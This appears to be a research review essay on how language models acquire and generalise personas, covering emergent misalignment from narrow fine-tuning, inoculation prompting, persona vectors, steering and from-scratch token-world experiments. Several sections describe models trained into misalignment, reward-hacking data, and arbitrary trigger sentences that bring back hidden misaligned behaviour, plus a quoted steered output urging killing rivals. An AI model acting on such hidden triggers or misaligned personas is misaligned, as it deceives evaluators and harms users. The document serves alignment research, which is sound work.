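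Another difficulty is that the model may be role-playing. An assistant that works out whom the user has in mind can imitate that person, and an imitation of Hitler would include his opinions. Early results from Berczi and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes treats the prompt as a request for role-play and sometimes shows no sign of doing so. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a way to investigate this by training probes to detect whether the persona changes what the model represents as true. It uses the same kind of biographical prompt, along with system prompts and fine-tuning.

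An inherited link can be invisible to the experimenter. Radmard reports that a model can infer a persona from a series of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies, and then act on that inference when asked about safety. Even if each answer carries only a little evidence about the persona, the evidence adds up over the series.

### A belief and what follows from it

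The most careful test of an inherited bundle draws on psychiatry. According to Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a person's core belief about themselves shapes how they react to, explain and cope with events. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on immediate reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions that expressed one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The events were the same for all six beliefs.

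The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. They looked at five kinds of item that the training had not covered, including items about how the model explains events and what it remembers. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, and the shift was about as large on these items as on those about immediate reactions.

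Wu and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not produce the shift. A turn towards gloom or cheerfulness could not explain it alone, because among replies with the right tone the models chose the trained belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance. The beliefs were not perfectly separated, since training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" even more. The trained belief also affected behaviour outside the questionnaire. On factual questions they had previously answered correctly, models trained on "incapable" answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on "capable".

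This is strong evidence that part of a bundle can bring out the rest. It is less clear whether the bundle belongs to a character, because the models' judgements about other people changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. The models may have learned the bundle from how people with these beliefs write, or from the many books that explain Beck's theory. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish his theory from others that divide beliefs about the self in the same way.

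### Links that an experimenter can change

| Experiment | What the model was given | What else appeared | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | Most of a password list | The rest of the list, barely above chance | Experimenter |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Reward for correct answers on A | Alice's name and her refusals on B | Experimenter |
| Betley, Cocola and colleagues | Archaic bird names | Nineteenth-century facts | Pretraining |
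| Berczi and colleagues | Harmless biographical facts | Hitler's name and views | Pretraining |
| Wu and colleagues | Immediate reactions | Explanations, coping and memory | Pretraining |

Only the sets of traits that a model already had look like characters, with opinions and beliefs, and the model can fill in parts of them that nobody showed it. When experimenters created the association themselves, the model produced either random strings or habits it had just learned under a name. There is therefore good evidence that a model completes personas it already had, but little evidence that it completes new ones.

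Experimenters can reassign the links between traits only if they created those links. Barzdukas and colleagues could have paired Alice's correct answers with a different habit on B, and their twenty characters do pair the same answers with different refusals. Nobody can reassign the links that malice already has in a finished model, so researchers who use a loaded trait can never separate the effect of an inherited link from the effect fine-tuning would have on any set of traits.

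A decisive experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could write stories about several characters, giving each one five unrelated habits chosen at random and leaving out names and other visible marks. They would train a model on these stories, then train it further on two of one character's habits and measure the other three. A control model would get the same training, but with the habits reshuffled among the characters in every story, so that each habit appeared just as often but no two consistently went together.

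## What do models trained from scratch add?

In the Bayesian form of the persona selection model, fine-tuning contributes only the new examples. A character's prior weight, P(h), and the probability that it gives a certain response, P(y | x, h), both come from pretraining. A researcher who starts with a pretrained model can estimate these quantities or look for traits where they hardly matter, but has to write the pretraining data to set them.

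Few groups can afford to train a large model from scratch. OLMo-3 7B's pretraining used about six trillion tokens, while the small models that Askin and colleagues trained on meaningless tokens needed about 250 million each. At that size an experimenter can pretrain a new model for every hypothesis, but the training data is much simpler than English.

### Reliable and unreliable speakers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked why a model trained on a mixture of true and false text can tell the two apart. They proposed that reliable sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on many facts. These features would let a model group the sources into a truthful persona and apply it to topics on which it has never compared those sources.

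"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" reports fine-tuning Alpaca, a finished chat model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise the share, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. This fits the paper's hypothesis that the model had learned a truthful persona from its pretraining text. But the model may just have learned to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false premise. The researchers could not remove the truthful persona from Alpaca's pretraining text to see whether the effect would disappear.

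In a world of arithmetic, they could. Each training example is an equation preceded by the name of an agent:

a | x op y = z

Every operator has two interpretations. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 under one and 1 under the other. The researchers chose at random which interpretation counts as true. Agent a gives the true result with probability p(a, op) and the false result otherwise.

In one version of this world, two agents are truthful on every operator, with p between 0.8 and 1, and two are untruthful on every operator, with p between 0 and 0.2. In the other version, each agent is truthful on a different set of operators, so no agent is reliable in general. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on each version, then trained a linear probe on half the operators to predict whether the model was about to answer truthfully. The probe worked better on the other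 half of the operators in the first version, where the same two agents are always the truthful ones.

The researchers also added new agents whose equations covered only some of the operators, and measured the model's predictions for the rest. When the data contained a truthful persona, the model gave the true result a higher probability for agents that had been more truthful elsewhere. Without such a persona, the results varied widely.

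The group matters because an agent's answers on one operator help predict its answers on others. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents are truthful 90% of the time on every operator, and the other half 10% of the time. If a new agent gives one true answer, there is a 90% chance it belongs to the truthful group, so the chance of a true answer on an unfamiliar operator is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two true answers, that chance is 89%. If reliability on different operators were unrelated, it would stay at 50%.

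Experiments on finished models have had trouble showing this kind of completion. Here the experimenters created the link between the habits, the model extended it to habits it had not seen from a given agent, and the effect weakened when they removed the link. Unlike "I am Alice", a new agent's name also gives no hint of its group. "Truthful" means little here, since the researchers chose the true interpretations at random and included as many untruthful agents as truthful ones. The model learned that certain agents share habits, which suits a study of arbitrary personas. But the personas are very limited, since there are only two, they differ in a single disposition, and no later training turns either of them into an assistant.

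### Steps, domains and tasks

The token worlds of Askin and colleagues include that later training. Each prompt is a task label followed by a random walk through a domain's graph of hidden steps. The smaller world has 48 steps, each domain uses 16 of them, and a walk is three to six steps long. The answer uses newly generated tokens for the chosen steps, so the model cannot simply copy tokens from the prompt. The model is not given step identities or domain names, so it has to infer both from recurring patterns.

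The aligned and misaligned rules for choosing the steps get their names only from the order of training, which has three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** A GPT-2-small model learns from scratch on every combination of domain and task. In the smaller world, 60% of the answers follow the misaligned rule, and in the larger world 50% do.
2. **Alignment.** The model trains for 3,000 steps on aligned answers only, again in every combination.
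3. **Narrow misalignment.** The model trains for eight or ten steps, with 16 examples in each, on misaligned answers from a single combination.

The researchers then measure how much the rate of misaligned answers has risen in each combination. An answer that follows neither rule counts as incoherent. A program can check all this exactly, which avoids the halo effects that might distort a language model's judgement of evil.

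For comparison, they built ordinary prompts for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on 4,100 harmful answers from one combination at a time. Here a language model scored the results, and its scores matched a human annotator's on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the task.

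### Where misaligned answers spread

In one experiment in the smaller world, the narrow training covered a task about unique and repeated steps in one domain. The last column shows the increase in misaligned answers for each task, as a range across all five domains.

| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs again | 84–93 |
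| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59–78 |
| First or last | Last step | First step | 28–39 |
| Second or penultimate | Second and last steps | Penultimate and first steps | 11–21 |
| Extremes or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11–21 |
| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

The domain made little difference to how much the trained task changed. The change was nearly as large in a domain whose graph had almost nothing in common with the training domain's. In the larger world, the researchers excluded two domains from all three stages, and the trained task still shifted by 21 to 37 points in those domains.

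They also gradually reduced how many transitions the domains shared with the training domain and how much the tasks' rules overlapped. Spread fell as either the domain or the task became less similar, but changing the task reduced it much more.

The natural-language grid showed the same pattern. In all three models, misbehaviour was usually most common when the test task matched the training task, and changing the topic made little difference. The training task also affected the overall rate of misbehaviour. Llama models trained on harmful tutoring gave misaligned answers 69% of the time across the twelve combinations, compared with 23% for those trained on harmful summaries. OLMo models trained on different domains all averaged between 45% and 48% misaligned answers.

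There are exceptions. In a separate experiment, a Qwen3 model learned to imitate another that had been trained on harmful medical tutoring. It gave misaligned answers to 75% of requests for medical advice but only 45% of requests for financial tutoring. Training on either advice or tutoring generally had a strong effect on the other, perhaps because the model tells the user what to do in both.

The design of the token worlds may explain part of the agreement. Every prompt starts with a label for the task, but the model has to infer the domain. A model that learned only "after this label, use the other rule" would apply the change in every domain and in no other task. Natural requests also make the task clear, as when a user asks for a summary, but their wording varies more.

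Askin and colleagues attribute the uneven spread between tasks to shared structure, such as choosing steps by position or count, but their own task definitions make this hard to accept. A walk never stays on the same step, so one step can fill more than half of it only if the length is odd and the walk returns to that step every other time. In all other walks, the majority task's aligned answer is the last step and its misaligned answer is the first. The first-or-last task uses exactly this rule, yet its misaligned answers rose by 28 to 39 points while those in the majority task hardly rose at all. In the larger world, the narrow training covered the first-or-last task itself, and misaligned answers in the majority task again barely changed.

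The model's departure from the aligned answer spread from the trained task to the first-or-last task. A learned preference for late steps alone can't explain this, because in a walk without repeats the misaligned answer is the last step in the trained task but the first step in the first-or-last task.

This pattern probably arose during alignment. In pretraining, the researchers drew the rule for each example at random, so the data contained no author who preferred misaligned answers in every task. Alignment then taught the aligned rules for all tasks together, and a few training steps in the other direction may have undone part of that shared change. The token worlds therefore show that the effects of narrow training can spread to other tasks without any villains in the pretraining text. This leaves open whether villains contribute to the spread in English, where both explanations are possible.

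They also cannot show how a prompt's room for harm affects the rate of misaligned answers. The researchers had a language model rate how much room each of 240 natural prompts left for a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with more room drew more misaligned answers. A request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves very little room, which may partly explain the low rates for summaries. A token prompt always has exactly two valid answers, so differences in room can't confound the results, but their effect can't be studied either.

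The researchers tested recovery only in natural language. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any combination of task and domain brought misbehaviour close to zero, even when neither matched the data that had misaligned it. They suspect that the models' extensive earlier safety training made recovery easy. One could test this in a token world by shortening the alignment stage.

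Adding authors would make these worlds more relevant to personas. If each author in the pretraining data used the misaligned rule for a fixed, randomly chosen set of tasks, the experimenter would know which habits belonged together. Narrow training on the misaligned rule for one of an author's tasks should then make the model use that rule more on the author's other tasks than on equally similar tasks outside the set. This design would combine the agents of Joshi and colleagues with a separate alignment stage.

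### Task difficulty and the pretraining mix

Askin and colleagues found a strong correlation between the aligned model's accuracy on a task and how far misaligned answers spread to other domains. Harder tasks were also harder to misalign in the training domain, so they repeated the comparison, measuring spread as a share of the change in that domain. The correlation weakened but remained. They suggest that a model uses the same computation for a familiar task in every domain, so changing it in one domain affects the others, while how the model handles a hard task depends more on the domain.

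The evidence for this is limited to six tasks in the smaller world. The aligned model scored at least 88% on all of them in the combinations shown, so a "hard" task here is one that the model does slightly less reliably. The natural-language experiments did not test difficulty, which would be awkward to measure there because skill at giving good financial advice has no exact accuracy score.

The experiment that most needed training from scratch varied the prior by pretraining four models in the larger world, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining answers. All four then had the same alignment training. After narrow training on the easiest task, 15% to 18% of answers outside the trained combination were misaligned, whatever the pretraining mix. After narrow training on the hardest task, listing every step that belongs to a hidden set, this share was about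 7% for the model pretrained on 32.5% misaligned answers and about 15% for the model pretrained on 100%. Relative to the rate in the trained combination, it rose from 20% to 37%, which implies that the rate in the trained combination rose only from about 35% to about 41%.

The researchers describe this as spread across domains, but the average covers all 95 other combinations in the world, most of which also involve a different task. The researchers also don't appear to have subtracted the aligned model's own rate from the averages. Misaligned answers that survived the alignment stage could therefore have inflated them, especially in the model pretrained only on misaligned answers. These leftover answers probably don't fully explain the rise, because the researchers used the same aligned models for the easy task, where the rate stayed flat. They could explain the whole rise only if the easy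 task happened to spread less by about the same amount.

Chance is a bigger worry, since each mix has only one model. If the rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of three points, a gap of eight points between two runs would be 1.9 standard deviations of the difference. The steady rise over four mixes makes chance a less likely explanation, but training a few more seeds would take little compute at this size.

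Nobody has run quite the same test in English, and Askin and colleagues consider it too expensive to do properly. The closest study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about good behaviour lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. This is further evidence that the effects of the pretraining mix can outlast alignment training, but the study measured how often a model misbehaves, not how far a narrow lesson generalises.

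### Pushing a model between the two rules

In both token worlds, steering along one direction in the activations could partly switch the model from one rule to the other. Askin and colleagues found this direction by comparing the aligned and misaligned models' activations on the same prompts and taking the main direction of the difference. They measured steering strength in multiples of the average difference along this direction. A persona vector, by contrast, comes from two sets of answers by a single model.

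| World | Model and change | Strength | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Aligned model, direction added | 5 | 96% → 23% | Rose correspondingly |
| Smaller | Misaligned model, direction subtracted | 3 | 55% → 64% | 42% → 32% |
| Larger | Aligned model, direction added | 5 | 76% → 54% | 22% → 44% |
| Larger | Misaligned model, direction subtracted | 5 | 38% → 44% | 58% → 49% |

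Pushing a model towards misaligned answers was easier than pushing it back. The misaligned answers here involve no malice, so malice cannot explain the asymmetry, as it might with real misbehaviour. The pretraining mix in the smaller world favoured misaligned answers, which might have made them easier to bring out, but a milder asymmetry also appeared in the larger world, where the mix was even. The researchers think narrow training leaves the model in a state that pushing along one direction can only partly undo.

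The counterbalanced design could show whether the asymmetry depends on the rules themselves or on the order of training. Experimenters would align a second model on the misaligned rules, then train it narrowly on the aligned ones. The researchers write that the same steering pattern also appears in English, but the figure they cite shows only the smaller token world. The comparison with English is therefore much weaker for steering than for the spread between tasks.

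### When do persona vectors form?

Researchers can also study checkpoints saved during someone else's pretraining run, a middle option between a token world and a finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The earliest checkpoint to yield usable vectors was at about 13 billion tokens, 0.22% of the way through pretraining. When they steered a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens towards evil and asked how a man named Alex would deal with business rivals, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

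These times are upper limits on when a representation appears. To build a vector, the researchers need coherent answers that show the trait, and checkpoints before 13 billion tokens could not produce enough of them. The model might represent malice before it can write a malicious sentence. The earliest available checkpoint of Apertus-8B, a second model they studied, was already 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and it also yielded working vectors.

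Early vectors also differ greatly from the final one, with a cosine similarity that started at about 0.3 and rose during training, mostly early on. In both models, malicious answers became more sadistic over time. Unlike in OLMo, evil vectors from the first 13 trillion of Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

The researchers ran two controls, at five checkpoints and with three random seeds each. One replaced the persona vector with a random direction of the same size. The other kept the same answers but shuffled which ones counted as showing the trait, then recomputed the vector. Both had effects close to zero, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score. It is therefore unlikely that just any sufficiently large vector would have produced the same effects, as random vectors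 partly did in Qwen 3.

The controls do not show that a vector is specific to its trait. The evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that their representations may be intertwined. Evil vectors built from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although each could steer the model in the other two formats. There may be several evil directions rather than a single one.

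Their main explanation for the differences in timing is that evil is simple and common online, while humour requires more skill. This is plausible, but they could not vary how common or how difficult a trait was, and they do not establish which pretraining data form the vectors.

With an arbitrary trait, experimenters could control both how often it appears in the training data and how difficult it is to learn. They could add a made-up habit to the text of invented speakers, at a rate of one document in ten thousand in one run and one in a million in another. They could also pair a simple habit, such as mentioning bees after a prohibition, with a harder one, such as mentioning bees only after a prohibition that the speaker considers unreasonable. They would know exactly when the first example appeared, and they could track the probability of the word "bees" from the first checkpoint, before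 the model could write coherent answers. If frequency sets the timing, the same habit should appear sooner in the run where it is more common.

### A persona written into the pretraining text

Minder and colleagues wrote a character into the training data themselves. They took about 500 million documents and added a short reflection to roughly a tenth of them. Each reflection comments on the preceding text in the first person, following a constitution of moral values and citing its relevant articles. A special token marks the speaker. A classifier had rated half of the annotated text harmful, and the rest was benign. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up only 0.55% of the training data.

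When asked about using a real person instead, Minder and colleagues said the advantage of a synthetic persona was control, because "we can specify exactly what it values and how it should reason". But they control only one of the millions of voices in the corpus, and the model still learns about honesty, cruelty and AI from the rest.

The researchers pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The reflections were spread throughout pretraining, confined to its final phase, included on both schedules, or left out. All models then had the same post-training, which included reflections in the persona's voice. The early and late versions learned from the same tokens, so timing was the only intended difference.

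Early reflections had a larger effect on values. Models trained with them from the start did better on multiple-choice questions about the constitution and took fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the other models put learning and creativity first. Adding the reflections only at the end of training did not improve choices in the dilemmas. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

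The early version's lead on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points at the larger scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since both the parameter count and the amount of data changed, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings hold for one configuration and seed. Preliminary results on the smaller model had suggested that early reflections protected best against jailbreaks. A reader pointed out that the difference was not statistically clear, and the researchers agreed that their safety tests were quite saturated.

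Several variations suggest that the character matters, not only the extra moral text. When Minder and colleagues wrote the reflections in the third person, or replaced them with summaries, the smaller model did little better on the constitution questions than one with no reflections. The benefit on the moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were in the persona's style, and reusing the marker token made little difference. The researchers call this connection between post-training and the persona "persona binding". It can be fragile, since changing the chat template at test time removed much of the resistance to jailbreaks, although it hardly affected the values.

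One of their tests comes close to using an arbitrary trait, because it tracks citations of article numbers, which have no prior meaning and so help show where a model learned them. For each of five articles of the constitution in turn, they removed every post-training example that cited it, then checked whether the assistant still cited it where relevant. A model pretrained without reflections never cited the missing article, since it had no way of knowing that the article existed. The model with early reflections cited the missing article at 21% of the normal rate on average, and did so for four of the five.

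This is also better evidence than the Alice and Bob experiments that part of a new persona can bring out the rest. The researchers created the habit, linked it to a speaker in pretraining and left it out of post-training, and it still appeared in the assistant. But the topic of a prompt might trigger the article number directly, because the two appeared together in the reflections. To rule this out, a second speaker would have to cite different articles on the same topics.

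Experimenters could create a fully arbitrary version by moving the test with five random habits per character into pretraining. Speakers who prefer even numbers, say, or mention rivers whenever the subject is money would replace the constitution. Comparing early and late insertion would then test whether the timing effect needs moral content. Early moral commentary might work by changing what a model learns from the harmful documents around it, which remarks about rivers would not do. If early habits still took hold more firmly than late ones, the advantage would come at least partly from the timing itself.

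## Can arbitrary traits be steered in the same way as loaded ones?

Developers can strengthen or weaken a trait by changing the prompts in a model's training data, its activations while it writes, or its weights. Training prompts allow the closest comparison between arbitrary and loaded traits, because researchers have run much the same experiment on both. The evidence on activations and weights comes mostly from loaded traits.

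### Naming a trait so that the model does not learn it

In October 2025, Tan and colleagues tried to teach a model only one of two traits that always occurred together in its training data. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, and it showed both traits on unrelated prompts too. They then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This time the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the system prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model spoke Spanish in ordinary letters. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

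They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often the model showed exactly one of the two traits under two test prompts that differed only in the words "Be concise".

| Trait named in training | English in capitals | Same, with "Be concise" | Spanish in ordinary letters | Same, with "Be concise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 75% | 4% | 0% |
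| Capitals | 0% | 0% | 100% | 96% |

No training example contained English in capitals, so the model had separated traits that always appeared together in training. But adding two words to the test prompt doubled the expression rate, so a single rate is weak evidence of how well the method works.

Tan and colleagues think the added line makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. If a model choosing between Spanish and English gives Spanish a probability of p, each Spanish training example pushes it towards Spanish with a force proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.1% without the line and 95% with it, the line reduces 1 − p from 0.999 to 0.05, which makes the push about a twentieth as strong. The line doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays the same.

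If this is right, the line need not mention Spanish, as long as it makes the model expect Spanish. The researchers tested this with invented labels by teaching Qwen that Alice answers in German and Bob in Spanish, then training it further on German answers. When the prompt for this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German even as Bob. When the prompt was "You are Alice", Bob kept speaking Spanish. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" gave no such protection, so the effect depended on the learned association between Alice and German. The same check can't be run on the word "malicious", because the model already has associations with it before the experiment starts.

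In a version where Alice wrote in capitals and Bob wrote in Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as naming Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than naming capitals. The researchers did not swap the names, so either the name or the trait could be responsible for the difference.

### From Spanish to malice

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and the odd but harmless tastes. Training with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour of writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation cut their rates of misaligned answers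 from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait worked better than placebo prompts.

The Bayesian form of the persona selection model correctly predicts the direction of this effect. In the earlier made-up example, a malicious character was 50 times as likely as a careful one to leave a security hole, and two examples raised the malicious character's weight from 1% to 96%. Suppose a prompt that asks for malice makes the careful character leave a hole 40% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. The ratio is then only 1.25, and two examples raise the malicious character's weight to just 1.6%. Taken literally, though, the formula implies that the prompt would only delay the change, because 30 examples would raise that weight to about 89%, and Betley and colleagues' insecure-code dataset has 6,000.

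The toy case therefore predicted the main result, but the two cases differ in whether the training data directly shows the trait that the prompt names. Every answer in the toy dataset is in Spanish, which is the trait its prompt names. The insecure-code prompt names a wish to harm people, which no answer in that dataset expresses but which the model would otherwise infer. Inferred traits may be easier to suppress than traits the model is shown directly.

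Wording also mattered for both kinds of trait. Calling the assistant "malicious" nearly eliminated misalignment, while calling it "evil" was much less effective. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and trained a fresh copy on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding a prompt about *hating* owls to the training data prevented the rise, but a prompt about loving birds did not. For this trait, at least, the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

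### What the toy case missed

A fixed training prompt can suppress a trait regardless of the prompt's meaning, because the model may learn to show the trait only when that prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by training models with irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". They also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model could not rely on one exact sentence.

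| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation also weakens the wanted trait | Rewording restores at least some of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs such as French and playful | Strong effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Insecure code | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |
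| Reward hacking | Moderate effect | Strong effect | Strong effect |

In the last three rows, the "wanted" trait is the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The toy cases correctly predicted that inoculation would weaken the wanted trait. Rewording the prompt usually brought back some of the unwanted trait as well.

Irrelevant prompts made Spanish and capitals generalise better, so a researcher who had tested only that pair would have wrongly concluded that such prompts do not weaken generalisation. The researcher might then have credited too much of the drop in misalignment to the meaning of the inoculation prompt. Testing French and playfulness would have made this error less likely. Results for two pairs of harmless traits can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from the results for malice. Riché and Warncke used one training run per condition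 and relatively weak models, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

A suppressed trait can also return more easily than the Spanish experiment suggested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

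They also inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models gave his name 31% of the time when a prompt used the format of the biographical training questions. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models, and failed outright in one. In the nine models where it worked, restoring the training line raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Inoculation had a smaller effect on the models' values. The models gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the line was restored.

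An arbitrary sentence can come to trigger a loaded trait in the same way. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than removing it* (2026) describes a model trained on harmful data with the sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all". Four sentences absent from its training then triggered misalignment as strongly as the Iceland sentence, though they did not do so in the untrained model.

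*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those produced by the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this recovery better than similarity between the texts. *Story Imprinting* had proposed a similar explanation for why habits carry over from stories to conversations, but had not measured the similarity.

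It is harder to test whether Spanish returns in this way, because any capable chat model speaks Spanish when asked. The test would need prompts that resemble the training line without asking for Spanish, such as "You always speak in riddles".

### Styles and misbehaviour in the same answers

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, measured harmless and harmful traits learned from the same responses. They took 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky financial, medical or sporting advice and rewrote its replies in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English or as poetry. Software detected the first two styles, and a language model judged the others.

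One experiment used an invented token with no prior meaning instead of an ordinary inoculation prompt. A 120-billion-parameter base model was first trained on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a mode named by this token and behave well elsewhere. It was then fine-tuned on the risky advice, with prompts that placed it in this mode. The tests omitted the token. Risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, and misalignment on other tests from 41% to 17%, compared with a model that had the same prompts but not the documents. All four styles still appeared outside the mode.

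This is good evidence that training can confine misbehaviour while letting a style spread. It does not show that countable styles behave differently from other styles. German and Shakespearean English carried over about as well as they did with ordinary inoculation, while capitals and poetry carried over less well. Each pair contains one style that software can detect and one that a judge has to identify.

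The researchers also wrote harmless versions of the documents, in which the token made the AI relate every query to baking, made it relate every query to the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These versions reduced risky advice by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 32 for the versions about unsafe behaviour. On the broader tests, the reductions were 13 and 20 points, so much of the broad effect did not depend on documents about misbehaviour. With reinforcement learning, the harmless versions failed to contain the misalignment, so the token's meaning mattered more there.

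Although the token had no prior meaning, risky advice could still be triggered without it. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode" raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better overall.

### What a countable style adds to a steering curve

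When researchers steer activations, they often plot a dose-response curve, which shows how much of a trait appears at each steering strength α. For capitals, the response can simply be

y(α) = upper-case letters / all letters

Graders counting the letters in a text should all get the same number, even when strong steering has turned the text into nonsense. A grader who scores how evil the text is from 0 to 100 has to interpret it, and a rise from 20 to 40 may not represent the same change as a rise from 60 to 80.

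Discarding incoherent answers makes this worse. Suppose strong steering raises half of the answers to an evil score of 90 and the rest to 40, for an average of 65. If the answers scoring 90 are also the incoherent ones, a researcher who discards them will report an average of 40. The measured score may then fall while the trait is still growing stronger. This could partly explain Bas and Novak's finding that trait expression rises and then falls.

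Capitals need not give a smooth curve either. After a model has written one word in capitals it is likely to continue, so the share may jump from almost nothing to almost everything. A more sensitive measure comes from Tan and colleagues, who asked questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H₂O, and tracked the probability of "WATER" and "Agua" during training. In a steering experiment, one could plot

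log [P("WATER") / P("Water")]

against α. If steering acts like a change in the model's prior, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, this quantity should change steadily even where the sampled answers jump. Honesty has no comparable pair of words that mean the same thing and differ only in the trait.

Researchers do not always use this advantage. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether their sampled answers were in capitals, although a short program could have done so.

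### The same heads for evil and humour

*Steering at the Source* looked for the parts of a model that produce a persona. It compared three traits related to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) with three kinds of personality: humorous, passionate and "loser", meaning chronically helpless. In each layer of a model, several attention heads work in parallel and their outputs add up. Let u be the persona vector of a layer's total attention output and uᵢ the part that comes from head i. The head's contribution score is

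sᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u⟩

Because the parts add up to u, the scores add up to the squared length of u. Each score therefore measures how much of u comes from that head.

The same few attention heads scored highly for all six traits: three in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering only these heads strengthened the traits with less loss of coherence than steering the whole residual stream. This suggests that a model uses some of the same components to express malice and humour. The study calls these heads "Style Modulation Heads" because they mostly change style and have little effect on factual content or instruction following.

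None of the six traits is arbitrary, since pretraining text contains many funny, passionate and helpless people. Repeating the analysis with arbitrary traits, such as writing in capitals or talking about bees, would show whether these heads are involved in any manner of speaking the model is told to adopt or only in those typical of recognisable kinds of people.

The study also found that steering strong enough to make a model's answers incoherent changed its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. An experimenter who checked for side effects only with MMLU would have missed the incoherence.

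### Where styles and values lie on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) looks more broadly at how traits relate to one another. For each of 275 roles, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each of three models and computed a role vector, much like a persona vector. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The roles fell in nearly the same order along the main direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was at the far end of this direction but nearer the middle of the others.

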